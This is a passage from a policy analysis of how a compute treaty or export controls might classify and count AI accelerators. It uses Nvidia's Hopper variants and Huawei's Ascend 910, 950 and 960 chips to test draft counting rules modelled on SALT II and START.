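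Buyers have few practical ways to add memory to a finished Hopper package, but on gaming cards the memory sits on the circuit board, where a skilled workshop can replace it. By 2025 Chinese workshops were selling modified RTX 4090 and RTX 4090 D cards with 48 gigabytes, twice what Nvidia had installed. Nvidia later supplied a version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes under the same name, as it had done with the A100. Since neither TPP nor density includes memory, these changes did not affect the scores of the cards or the chip.

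The H800's slower links are harder to classify. A Hopper chip's links carry 50 GB/s each, so the H100's 900 GB/s corresponds to 18 links and the H800's 400 GB/s to eight. Nvidia could have disabled the other ten with fuses, in firmware, or by leaving them unwired on the circuit board. An inspector could look for missing wiring and measure the speed between two chips in a working server, but the measurement would not show whether Nvidia had used fuses or firmware.

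More generally, a performance test shows only that a chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test, because firmware can easily make it run slower than its circuits allow. A government that wanted to hide spare capacity would need to slow the chip only while inspectors were testing it. Inspectors would therefore want to choose the chips at random, load firmware that both sides had examined, and perhaps return to the data centre later.

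Under a January 2026 American export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment of certain chips before it leaves for China. The laboratory chooses its own samples from each batch and checks the exporter's figures for total processing performance (TPP), memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since the launch or an earlier shipment, so it can't quietly improve a chip and keep the name. But the rule doesn't provide for a second test after a buyer has had the chips for a year.

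### Licences for the H20 and H200

Staying below the thresholds protected the H20 for less than a year and a half. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had not reduced these features, and BIS had left them out of its 2023 thresholds. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

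The government reversed its position that summer. Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had assured it of licences, and officials began issuing them in August. According to IFP, they approved the H20 only in limited quantities. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another reduced Nvidia chip, ostensibly to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The BIS rule that followed in January replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, though it did not promise licences. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. BIS also named a competing AMD chip, the MI325X, whose published throughput gives a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have fitted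 a threshold to existing products, the reverse of 2023, when Nvidia fitted its products to the government's thresholds.

BIS also removed much of the reason to design another special chip for China. The new policy covered only products that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. It limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number the manufacturer had shipped to American customers, so a chip with no American customers would have a limit of zero.

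Each H200 had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collected a 25 percent duty there, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Before Washington settled the licence conditions, the Commerce Department shared its proposals with Nvidia, which collected suggestions from the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance and possibly two others, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites the summary. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the suggestions.

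The US approved far more chips for sale to China than were delivered. Reuters reported that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. On 25 February, Nvidia said it had a licence for only small amounts of the H200 and no revenue from them yet, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Ten Chinese companies later received permission to buy up to 75,000 each but held off on guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's (2026) *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

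James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s entered mainland China in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while around 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

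In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cautions that this figure may include chips other than the H200. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth $12 billion at $20,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of those chips as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

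On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say why it had stopped or whether it would start again. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, American rules still allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 and the H200 to vetted Chinese companies, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

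## Huawei's Ascend 910 line: one name, several chips

Nvidia gave each of its reduced Hopper chips a new name, although they all use the same die design. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI accelerators, instead sold at least three different products as the Ascend 910 between 2019 and 2025, sometimes adding a letter after the number.

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 publicly. Most of what outsiders know about the later chips comes from server manuals, research papers and teardowns, in which a laboratory opens a chip and examines its parts.

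| | 910 | 910B | 910C, per die | 910C, per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Maker of the dies | TSMC | SMIC and TSMC, by most accounts | TSMC in the samples examined | TSMC in the samples examined |
| Active cores | 30–32 | 20–25 | 24 or 25 | 48 or 50 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 256–320 trillion | 280–400 trillion | 379 trillion | 758 trillion |
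| Memory | 32 GB | 32 or 64 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,200 GB/s | 800 or 1,600 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s | 3,200 GB/s |

Huawei's launch announcement (2019) gave the figure of 256 trillion, along with a speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a maximum power of 310 watts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took most of the other figures for the 910 and the 910B from Huawei's technical documents and checked the speeds by calculation. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a peak speed per die for the 910C, and the package figure is twice that. The factories were identified from teardowns, company statements and, in SMIC's case, mostly inference.

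### A new design under the old name

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the original Ascend 910 on its 7-nanometre process. The compute die measured 456 square millimetres, and a separate die in the package handled input and output. Huawei sold the chip in five models. In 2020 American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, and production stopped.

The 910B first appeared in Huawei's documents in October 2022. One of the five original models was already called the 910 B, with a space, so "Ascend 910 B" on an invoice could refer to either generation.

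The two generations also overlap in speed, so peak speed alone is not enough to find the boundary between them. The slowest 910B reaches 280 trillion operations per second and the fastest reaches 400 trillion, while the fastest original model reaches 320 trillion. The fastest 910B is therefore 25 percent faster than the fastest original model, but that model is itself 25 percent faster than the chip Huawei announced in 2019.

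Part of the increase came from a change in how Huawei counted. CSET attributed half of the 80 trillion difference between the two fastest models to a higher clock speed, and a quarter to a second vector unit in each core. Vector units do simpler calculations than the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI. The remaining quarter came from Huawei counting the vector units as well as the matrix units, when in 2019 it had counted only the matrix units. By the new method the original chip would have been rated at 340 trillion, so the real gain was 60 trillion.

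The two ways of counting still give different figures for the same hardware. Xue and colleagues list a 910B with 20 active cores at 294.9 trillion operations per second, while CSET's formula gives 313 trillion for the 910B3, a 20-core model. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, the lower figure equals 8,192 operations per core per cycle. CSET used 8,704, and the vector units presumably account for the other 512. The two totals differ by 6 percent, which would have been enough to classify a missile as a new type under SALT II.

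Features other than peak speed are better evidence that the 910B is a new design. Its shared cache, a store of fast memory on the die, grew from 32 to 192 megabytes. It uses a newer kind of external memory with 30 percent more bandwidth. Its matrix units can work directly with 32-bit numbers, whereas programmers using the original chip have to approximate such calculations with 16-bit numbers, as *SGEMM-cube* (2025) explains. Huawei also separated the matrix and vector units into different cores. According to *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025), this simplifies the chip's control logic but can slow the movement of data between the two.

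CSET nevertheless found the cores of the two generations very similar, and it couldn't tell why the 910B has fewer active ones. It reported that Huawei had turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, whose 7-nanometre process had low yields and limited capacity. Huawei may have kept a 32-core layout and switched off the faulty cores, or it may have designed a die with fewer cores so that SMIC could fit more dies on each silicon wafer. CSET calculated that removing six cores from the original die would have shrunk it to 422 square millimetres and raised the number per wafer from 120 to 131, although the larger cache would have used some of the space saved.

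A treaty inspector would want to know which explanation is right. If the layout has 32 cores, every 910B contains between 7 and 12 inactive ones, some of which may work. If Huawei designed a smaller die, the chip may have few or no spare cores.

Either way, Huawei changed the cache, the cores and the memory, and needed at least two years to redesign the chip and get it made in China. That is far more work than Nvidia did to turn the H100 into the H20. The 910B is best understood as a new design with an old name, much as the Topol-M kept the designation "RS-12M Variant 2" after the United States and Russia had begun to treat it as a separate type.

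### Four grades of the 910B

Huawei sorts the 910B into at least four grades, from the 910B1 to the 910B4, as chipmakers commonly do with dies of uneven quality. According to CSET's reconstruction, the 910B1 has 25 active cores and performs 400 trillion operations per second. The 910B3 and 910B4 both have 20 active cores, but the 910B3 performs 313 trillion operations per second and the 910B4 performs 280 trillion. The 910B2 runs at the same clock speed as the 910B3 and presumably has more active cores.

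CSET corrected some of Huawei's numbers. The documents listed the 910B3 with the same core count and clock speed as the 910B4 but higher performance, which is impossible if each core does the same work per cycle. CSET concluded that the 910B3 runs at 1.8 gigahertz, not the stated 1.65. For the 910B4, some documents list 1.5 gigahertz and others 1.65. Huawei also seems to have cut the 910B1 from 25 active cores to 24 without renaming it. These are probably clerical errors and routine revisions, but if Huawei's figures went into a treaty database, a suspicious government might not see them that way.

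A treaty could treat all four grades as one type and count each chip as having the 910B1's speed, as START did with warhead counts. A country with 100,000 910B4 chips would then use as much of its allowance as a country with 100,000 910B1 chips, despite having 30 percent less computing power. The manufacturer couldn't easily avoid this by making only the best grade, because flaws in the silicon limit how many dies qualify. The country would therefore want each grade counted separately, and other governments would then ask for evidence that nobody could turn a lower grade into a higher one.

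That evidence would be mixed for the 910B3 and the 910B4. They have the same number of cores, so the difference in peak speed comes from the clock, which manufacturers can generally change through firmware. Raising the 910B4's clock from 1.65 to 1.8 gigahertz would give it the same peak speed as the 910B3, if the die could run that fast.

But the 910B4 has two stacks of memory, holding 32 gigabytes, while the other grades have four, holding 64. It also has half their memory bandwidth. An AI model that fills 40 gigabytes fits in a 910B3 but not in a 910B4 at any clock speed. As with Nvidia's Hopper packages, an inspector could see the difference and an owner could not easily reverse it. The most lasting difference between these two grades is therefore in memory, which the American thresholds of 2023 left out.

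The difference between the 910B1 and the 910B3 is harder to assess. The two chips differ mainly by five cores, and Huawei does not seem to have said whether it disables those cores with fuses or in firmware.

### One package, two dies

Huawei made its next chip by putting two dies in one package. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo, Lin and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, called the chip simply the Ascend 910. They described two identical compute dies, each with 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, that share eight stacks of memory and exchange data over a fast link.

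*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), which describes the same computer system, calls the chip the 910C, but *AMLA* (2025) and *SMC-AI* (2026) again call the two-die version the Ascend 910. An official who looked up "Ascend 910" in Huawei's 2019 announcement would find a figure of 256 trillion operations per second, while the two-die version performs about 758 trillion.

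Readers can calculate the chip's peak speed from a test by Zuo and colleagues. They reported that each package processed 6,688 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second the chip can perform. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the chip does 16-bit arithmetic at half that rate, as the original did, it performs about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, close to the figure from Xue and colleagues.

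Xue and colleagues put the 910C's TPP at about 12,100 per package and 6,060 per die. A treaty that banned any item with a TPP above 10,000 would ban the chip if "item" meant a package and allow it if "item" meant a die. Performance density would not distinguish the package from the die, because a second identical die doubles both the TPP and the area.

Outside analysts may already have confused the two ways of counting. CSET noticed that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the best 910C and later only 24. It concluded that Huawei had reduced the chip to the level of the 910B, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. But 50 is the total for two dies of 25 cores each, and Zuo and colleagues gave 24 as the count for one die. Huawei may have lowered the count by only one core per die and switched from counting the whole package to counting one die.

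The package is the easier unit to inspect. Huawei sells the chips as packages, technicians install them in servers that way, and nobody can separate the dies without ruining the product. But counting by package would encourage companies to put more dies into each one. If a treaty allowed a country 100,000 accelerators, Huawei could double the computing power within that limit by selling two-die 910Cs instead of chips with only one of the same dies.

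Counting dies would remove that incentive. It would also match how engineers use the 910C, since each die has its own network connections and software can assign each one a separate part of an AI model. But dies vary greatly in performance. The single die in Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 2.6 times as many as one die of a 910C. A limit on the number of dies would favour whoever could make the largest and fastest ones, at present American designers and TSMC.

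The choice between counting packages and counting dies affects large numbers of chips. In September 2026 Huawei said that more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes" were in service, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A full CloudMatrix384 system has 384 packages, each with two dies. If all the super-nodes were that size, they would contain at least 384,000 accelerators counted by package, or 768,000 counted by die.

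A count of packages would also miss dies that Huawei had not yet packaged. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of memory. If Huawei produced all 1.5 million dies and made 300,000 910Cs, which use two dies each, 900,000 dies would be left over. A country could store them while a treaty was in force and package them soon after leaving it, if it could get the memory.

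### Dies from TSMC and from SMIC

When the 910B appeared, outside analysts took it for a Chinese-made chip. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that SMIC made it on its 7-nanometre process, and CSET thought the same. American rules had prevented TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, so SMIC was the obvious candidate.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined the dies of a 910B in 2024. In August 2025 it announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025). That October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C, along with parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

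According to Notebookcheck, TSMC answered that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one. That supports the common description of the 910C as two 910B dies in one package. Xue and colleagues' figures also fit that description, since they show a 910C die with the same cache and memory bandwidth as a 910B but more active cores.

Huawei reportedly obtained the dies through a shell company. McGuire put the number at nearly three million, made in 2023 and 2024, which would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. He wrote that no outsider knows how many 910B and 910C chips came entirely from Chinese factories, and that TSMC may have made nearly all of the dies. The teardowns are physical evidence that TSMC made some of them, but they covered too few samples to confirm that it made nearly all. The public evidence for SMIC's share is mostly documents,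 production estimates and the lack of another legal supplier.

A chip's origin matters under American export law because it bears on whether someone broke a rule in making the chip. Origin would matter less under a treaty that limited computing power. If a TSMC die and an SMIC die perform equally well, classifying them as separate types would give one a lower count than the other for no military or economic reason. Separate types would also let a country obtain a new type by moving production to another factory.

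Knowing which factory made a die would still help inspectors. Two factories generally need different layouts for the same design, so a laboratory can often tell their dies apart. If a country declared that it had stopped buying foreign dies in 2024, a recently made foreign die in a new server would be evidence that the declaration was false. A treaty could require each side to declare the factory as a characteristic of a variant, much as START recorded different versions of one missile. It could still attribute the same computing power to each variant, but governments would need a safeguard in case one factory's dies turned out to be faster or had more working cores in reserve.

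### The Powerstar processor

An existing chip can also be sold under a new name. In May 2023 the Chinese computer maker PowerLeader introduced the Powerstar P3-01105, a central processor for ordinary computers rather than an AI accelerator, as its own product. Technology journalists soon noticed that it looked almost the same as Intel's Core i3-10105, an inexpensive American processor from 2021. Published test results showed that both chips had four cores and a base clock speed of 3.7 gigahertz. PowerLeader later said it had launched the product with Intel's support.

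Someone who relied on the names would have recorded a new Chinese processor and no import from the United States, but a physical comparison pointed to an existing American processor. Software tests can help with such a comparison, but a processor's reported name is weak evidence because the manufacturer can change it without changing the circuits.

With AI chips, a government could use the same method to hide imported accelerators among domestic ones, or to claim a separate allowance for hardware it had already declared. The Ascend 910 poses the reverse problem, since someone who relied on its name could mistake a new chip for an old one. Inspectors could detect both by comparing a sample with a reference chip of each declared type, if the treaty let them open some packages. Each comparison might destroy a chip, but chips are much cheaper and more numerous than missiles.

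### The American list of names

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to discourage companies around the world from using Huawei's accelerators. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from buying, selling, using or servicing an item covered by American export law if they know of a violation connected with it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) presumed that advanced Chinese chips fell under this prohibition, because their designers or factories had probably used American technology without the necessary licence. It named the 910B, 910C and 910D.

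BIS called its list of named chips illustrative and promised to update it as needed. The guidance applied to any chip that met the numerical thresholds in the export rules and came from a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. By CSET's figures, all four grades of the 910B met the thresholds, although the 910B4, with a TPP of about 4,480, might have fallen into the lower of the two control classes.

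The list was less reliable for checking invoices. It misspelled one entry as "Ascent 910D" and left out the plain Ascend 910. The omission was reasonable if that name meant the 2019 chip, which TSMC made before the United States cut Huawei off. But a month later Zuo and colleagues used the same name for the 910C, so a buyer relying on the list could miss a 910C invoiced as an Ascend 910. A cautious buyer could also wrongly refuse an old 910 B by mistaking it for a 910B.

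The list also omitted the chips Huawei planned to sell next. That September Huawei published a roadmap that went on to the Ascend 950, 960 and 970, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. BIS had listed none of these three, but it had listed the 910D, which Forrester's summary does not mention. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10* shows no later revision, though a tracker can miss one.

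The guidance still covered the Ascend 950, because the chip's announced speed gives it a TPP of about 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800. A treaty that limited only the chips on a closed list would have missed it. SALT II suggests a partial remedy, since its ban on the SS-16 also named the missile's third stage. A treaty that named the 910B's die would also cover the 910C and any other package built from that die, whatever Huawei called it. It would still miss the 950 if Huawei had designed a new die for that chip.

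### The Ascend 950 and 960

By late 2026 Huawei had stopped relying on the number 910, but the number 950 also covered two chips, the 950PR and the 950DT. Huawei announced the same computing speed for both, 1,000 trillion 8-bit or 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but gave them different memory. The 950PR, for the stage at which a model processes a user's text, has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s. The 950DT, for training and for generating answers, has 144 GB with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. The equal speeds suggest that the two chips share a die design.

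Later figures don't exactly match the announcement. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), a Russian report from November, gives the 950PR 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 11 percent below the announced speed. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives the 950DT 1,034 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. These figures put their TPPs at about 7,100 and 8,300, so the two chips may not be equally fast. Neither outlet is a strong source for specifications, but figures that a company announced before the chips existed might also be unreliable as a basis for a treaty.

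Both 950 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, despite the higher number in their name. McGuire, comparing whole packages, pointed this out and suggested that Huawei was struggling to manufacture advanced chips in China. At a TPP of 8,000, a 950 scores about a third less than a whole 910C but about a third more than a single 910C die. Whether Huawei's dies got worse therefore depends partly on how many compute dies a 950 contains.

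In September 2026 Huawei said that systems based on the 950 were already in large-scale commercial use, but gave no details. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, adoption of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD did not seem rapid, and it was unclear which systems Huawei meant. Huawei had advertised the SuperPoD with up to 8,192 accelerators but had shown one with 1,024. According to the Russian report, DeepSeek planned to use Ascend 950 chips for the initial training of its next large model, V5, after using Chinese chips mainly to run finished models.

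Huawei then split the next generation too. Its 2025 roadmap listed a single Ascend 960, but by September 2026 the chip had become two (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

The 960PR and 960DT will both perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the 960PR is supposed to perform 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the 960DT only 4,000 trillion. If those are dense speeds, the 960DT's TPP is 16,000 in either format, while the 960PR's is 16,000 in 8-bit arithmetic and 32,000 in 4-bit. A treaty that scored chips only on 8-bit arithmetic would rate the two equally. One that used each chip's highest score in any format would rate the 960PR twice as high, although it would be no faster for training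 in 8-bit arithmetic.

Software can change a chip's output without affecting any of these figures. TecnoAndroid reported that DeepSeek had raised the output of each 950DT from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second by using new software and dividing the model among 64 chips instead of 32. The 950DT's peak speed and memory stayed the same, so its classification under a treaty based on hardware would not have changed.

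## Testing possible type rules on the same chips

No treaty sorts accelerators into types, but we can draft rules and see how they would classify the Nvidia and Huawei chips. Each of the four clauses below also gives every chip a value equal to its peak throughput in dense 16-bit operations per second.

| Rule | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Name rule | All accelerators that a company sells under one product name are one type. Each counts at the throughput of the fastest version with that name. |
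| Die rule | All accelerators whose compute dies share a circuit design are one type, whichever factory made them. Each compute die counts at the throughput of the fastest die of that design. |
| Margin rule | An accelerator is a new type if it differs from every declared type in its number of compute dies, or by 10 percent or more in throughput, memory capacity, memory bandwidth or link speed. Each counts at the throughput of its own type. |
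| Exemption rule | Accelerators count as they would under the die rule. A reduced version counts at its own throughput if its manufacturer has proved to inspectors that nobody can restore the rest. |

The margin rule is based on SALT II and START, and uses the same 10 percent figure that START used for launch weight and length. The exemption rule is based on the treatment of converted bombers. START had no procedure for converting a ballistic missile, according to the commentary on its definitions hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

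The name rule resembles how START treated some military sites. Certain kinds of facility counted only if a government had declared them in the treaty's database, while a submarine base counted whenever it matched the treaty's description. A list of product names works like the database, except that companies choose the names.

### Seven chips under four rules

The verdicts in this table are this report's own analysis. Values are in trillions of operations per second, and the 910B1 and 910B4 represent the best and lowest grades of Huawei's 910B. The table assumes that the 910C contains two dies of the 910B design, as most of the evidence suggests.

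| Chip | Name rule | Die rule | Margin rule | Exemption rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Own type, 989 | GH100 type, 989 | Own type, 989 | GH100 type, 989 |
| H800 | Own type, 989 | GH100 type, 989 | New type, 989 | GH100 type, 989 |
| H20 | Own type, 148 | GH100 type, 989 | New type, 148 | GH100 type, between 148 and 989 |
| H200 | Own type, 989 | GH100 type, 989 | New type, 989 | GH100 type, 989 |
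| 910B1 | 910B type, 400 | 910B type, 400 | Own type, 400 | 910B type, 400 |
| 910B4 | 910B type, 400, or own type, 280 | 910B type, 400 | New type, 280 | 910B type, between 280 and 400 |
| 910C | Own type, 758 | 910B type, two dies, 800 | New type, 758 | 910B type, two dies, 800 |

The 910B4 has two possible results under the name rule because the clause doesn't say whether a grade number is part of a product name. Huawei would prefer that the number be part of the name, since each 910B4 would then count for 30 percent less.

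The H20's throughput is 85 percent below the H100's. That is outside the 10 percent margin, so the H20 is a new type under the margin rule and counts at 148. Under the die rule it counts at 989, because other products with a GH100 die reach that speed, which is 6.7 times the H20's throughput as sold.

The H20 could have any of four values under the exemption rule, because Nvidia made two cuts. It left 78 compute units active instead of 132, and it slowed those 78. If Nvidia proved that both cuts were permanent, the H20 would count at 148. If it proved only that nobody could turn the disabled units back on, the value would be 989 × 78 ÷ 132, or 584. If it proved only that the slower rate was permanent, the value would be 148 × 132 ÷ 78, or 250. If it proved neither, the value would stay at 989.

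The 910C is a new type under the margin rule because it has two compute dies. If the rule compared single dies instead, the result would depend on the margin. A 910C die performs 379 trillion operations per second and a 910B1 performs 400 trillion, a difference of 5.3 percent. They would be one type under START's 10 percent margin but two under SALT II's 5 percent margin. But the difference may exist only because a Huawei chip's operations can be counted with or without its vector units. If the 379 trillion figure leaves them out, including them would raise it to about 403 trillion, almost the same as the 910B1. A 5 percent rule could therefore classify a chip as a new type when its hardware had not changed.

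The name rule has a different problem with the 910C, because Huawei's engineers have also called it the Ascend 910, which is the name of the 2019 chip. The draft clause counts all chips with the same name at the speed of the fastest version, so every surviving 2019 chip would also count at 758, almost three times its real speed.

The name rule would also fail to class Nvidia's later H20 as a new type, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory, 47 percent more than the original. The margin rule would class it as a new type, though both versions have the same value of 148.

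### Why a margin works badly for chips

START's margins made it expensive to relabel a missile as a new type, but a manufacturer can reduce a chip's throughput by 10 percent with a firmware change.

Suppose a treaty lets a country hold as much throughput as 100,000 H100s provide. The country slows its H100s by 10 percent and declares them a new type with a value of 890. It can now hold about 111,000 of them, and if it later removes the slowdown, it will be 11 percent over the cap. If it slowed them as much as the H20, it could hold 668,000 chips, and fully restoring them would give it 6.7 times the permitted throughput. The 6.7 figure is an upper bound, since there is no well-documented case of anyone restoring an H20.

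A treaty could make this harder by borrowing START's combined test, under which extra throw-weight made a missile a new type only if the first stage had also changed in length. For chips, a difference in throughput might count only if the compute die's area also differed by at least 5 percent. All four Nvidia products have a die of 814 square millimetres, so they would be one type, as under the die rule. An inspector can measure the area after opening a package.

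The combined test would not count a new design as a new type if it was much faster but no larger. START closed the equivalent gap for missiles by limiting how far the throw-weight of an existing type could grow. A chip treaty could limit growth in throughput in the same way, so that a much faster die of the same size would be either a new type or a violation.

### Who gains from each rule

Under the name rule or the margin rule, a buyer under a cap can hold more than six H20s in place of each H100. That gives Nvidia, or any other maker of cut-down chips, a reason to keep selling them. Under the die rule, an H20 uses as much of a buyer's allowance as an H200, which is the better chip in almost every respect. Few buyers would choose the H20 unless it was much cheaper or the only one they could get.

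Even under a favourable rule, demand might be weak. In December 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said, "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China; they won't accept that," according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Huang had an interest in saying this because he was seeking permission to sell the H200. But Chinese regulators had already banned imports of the H20.

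The exemption rule would reward manufacturers that could prove how they had reduced a chip, information Nvidia has mostly kept secret. The burden of proof would fall on the manufacturer, which knows how the chip was reduced. American export law already works this way for some chips. Factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips from designers without official approval are controlled accelerators, and in November 2026 the government narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

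A state whose factories produce many flawed dies would lose most from the die rule. If it had 10,000 910B1s and 90,000 910B4s, its real throughput would be 29.2 million trillion operations per second, but its total under the die rule would be 40 million trillion, or 37 percent more. Its total under the margin rule would be correct. Under the exemption rule, the state might be able to prove that the disabled cores were permanently off but not that the clock speed was fixed. Each 910B4 would then count as about 313 trillion operations per second, the speed of the 910B3, which has the same number of cores.

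Joining dies brings little advantage under any of the four clauses, because the clauses limit throughput, not the number of accelerators. The die rule even overcounts the 910C by about 5 percent. A state that relies on joined dies would benefit from a simple limit on the number of packages, or from a loosely written name rule that let it declare the 910C as an old Ascend 910.

The United States and China would probably disagree about how to count the H20s already in China. If Chinese companies held 100,000 of them, they would count as about 15,000 H100s under the margin rule and 100,000 under the die rule. American data centres mostly use full versions, which count the same under every rule in the table. The United States would therefore have reason to prefer the die rule and China the margin rule, regardless of the technical merits. If China later bought mostly H200s, it would have less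 reason to object to the die rule.

### Missile parts and chip parts

The number of stages in a missile corresponds roughly to the number of compute dies in a package. Both are whole numbers, but a treaty has to define what counts. START's negotiators had to exclude the bus from the count of stages, and a chip treaty would have to exclude memory stacks and the separate input and output die in the original Ascend 910. Because a 910C is close to being two chips, whereas a missile with an added stage is still one missile, a treaty can account for the second die by doubling the chip's value without creating a new type.

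Propellant is harder to match to a feature of chips. Manufacturing process is similar in that a company can't change it once a die is finished, just as a country can't convert a finished missile from liquid to solid fuel. But two factories can make the same design with the same throughput, so the factory doesn't matter under the die rule. If a new process created a new type, a country could get a new type by changing suppliers.

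The kind of memory also resembles propellant in that it affects what the product is good for. The H200 suits some work better than the H100 because its memory is larger and faster. But Nvidia did not change the die, so under a treaty that limited throughput, classifying the H200 as a new type would only add another entry with the same value, 989.

Throw-weight and throughput are the closest match. Both measure capability, which an owner can understate by flying a missile with a light load or slowing a chip with firmware. Arms-control negotiators dealt with this by calculating capability under fixed assumptions. In the SALT II text reprinted by the National Academies, a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" until it ran out of fuel, whether or not anyone had flown it that far.

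A chip's throughput can be calculated too, by multiplying its active cores by the operations per core per cycle and by the clock speed. For the 910B3, 20 cores × 8,704 operations × 1.8 billion cycles per second gives 313 trillion operations per second. The uncertain inputs are the core count and the clock speed. As a precaution, a treaty could count every unit on the die, active or not. The GH100 has 144 units, of which the H100 uses 132, so at the same clock speed the H100's calculated throughput would rise from 989 to 1,079 trillion operations per second. Nvidia would object that many dies have faulty units, but START also counted some unused capacity when it set a minimum warhead count for new missiles.

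### Where the comparison breaks down

A more powerful missile is usually longer, heavier or wider, and can carry more, but a chip can become worse at one task and better at another, as the H20 did. A treaty that rated the H20 by its throughput of 148 teraflops would be about right for training and far too low for answering questions from a few users at a time. The treaty could keep separate totals for throughput and memory bandwidth, but then two governments with different mixes of chips would argue over which total mattered more.

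Low-precision arithmetic also complicates the scoring. IFP lists Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, as performing three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. The American export rules multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so the B300's 4-bit score is one and a half times its 8-bit score. Hopper chips can store a model's parameters in 4 bits but can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so using 4-bit parameters doesn't raise their score.

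The choice of format can change a comparison between countries. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. IFP thought that most training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic, so the higher, 4-bit figure would have overstated the American lead in training at the time. New software could make that figure more accurate by letting more training use 4-bit arithmetic, without any change to the chips.

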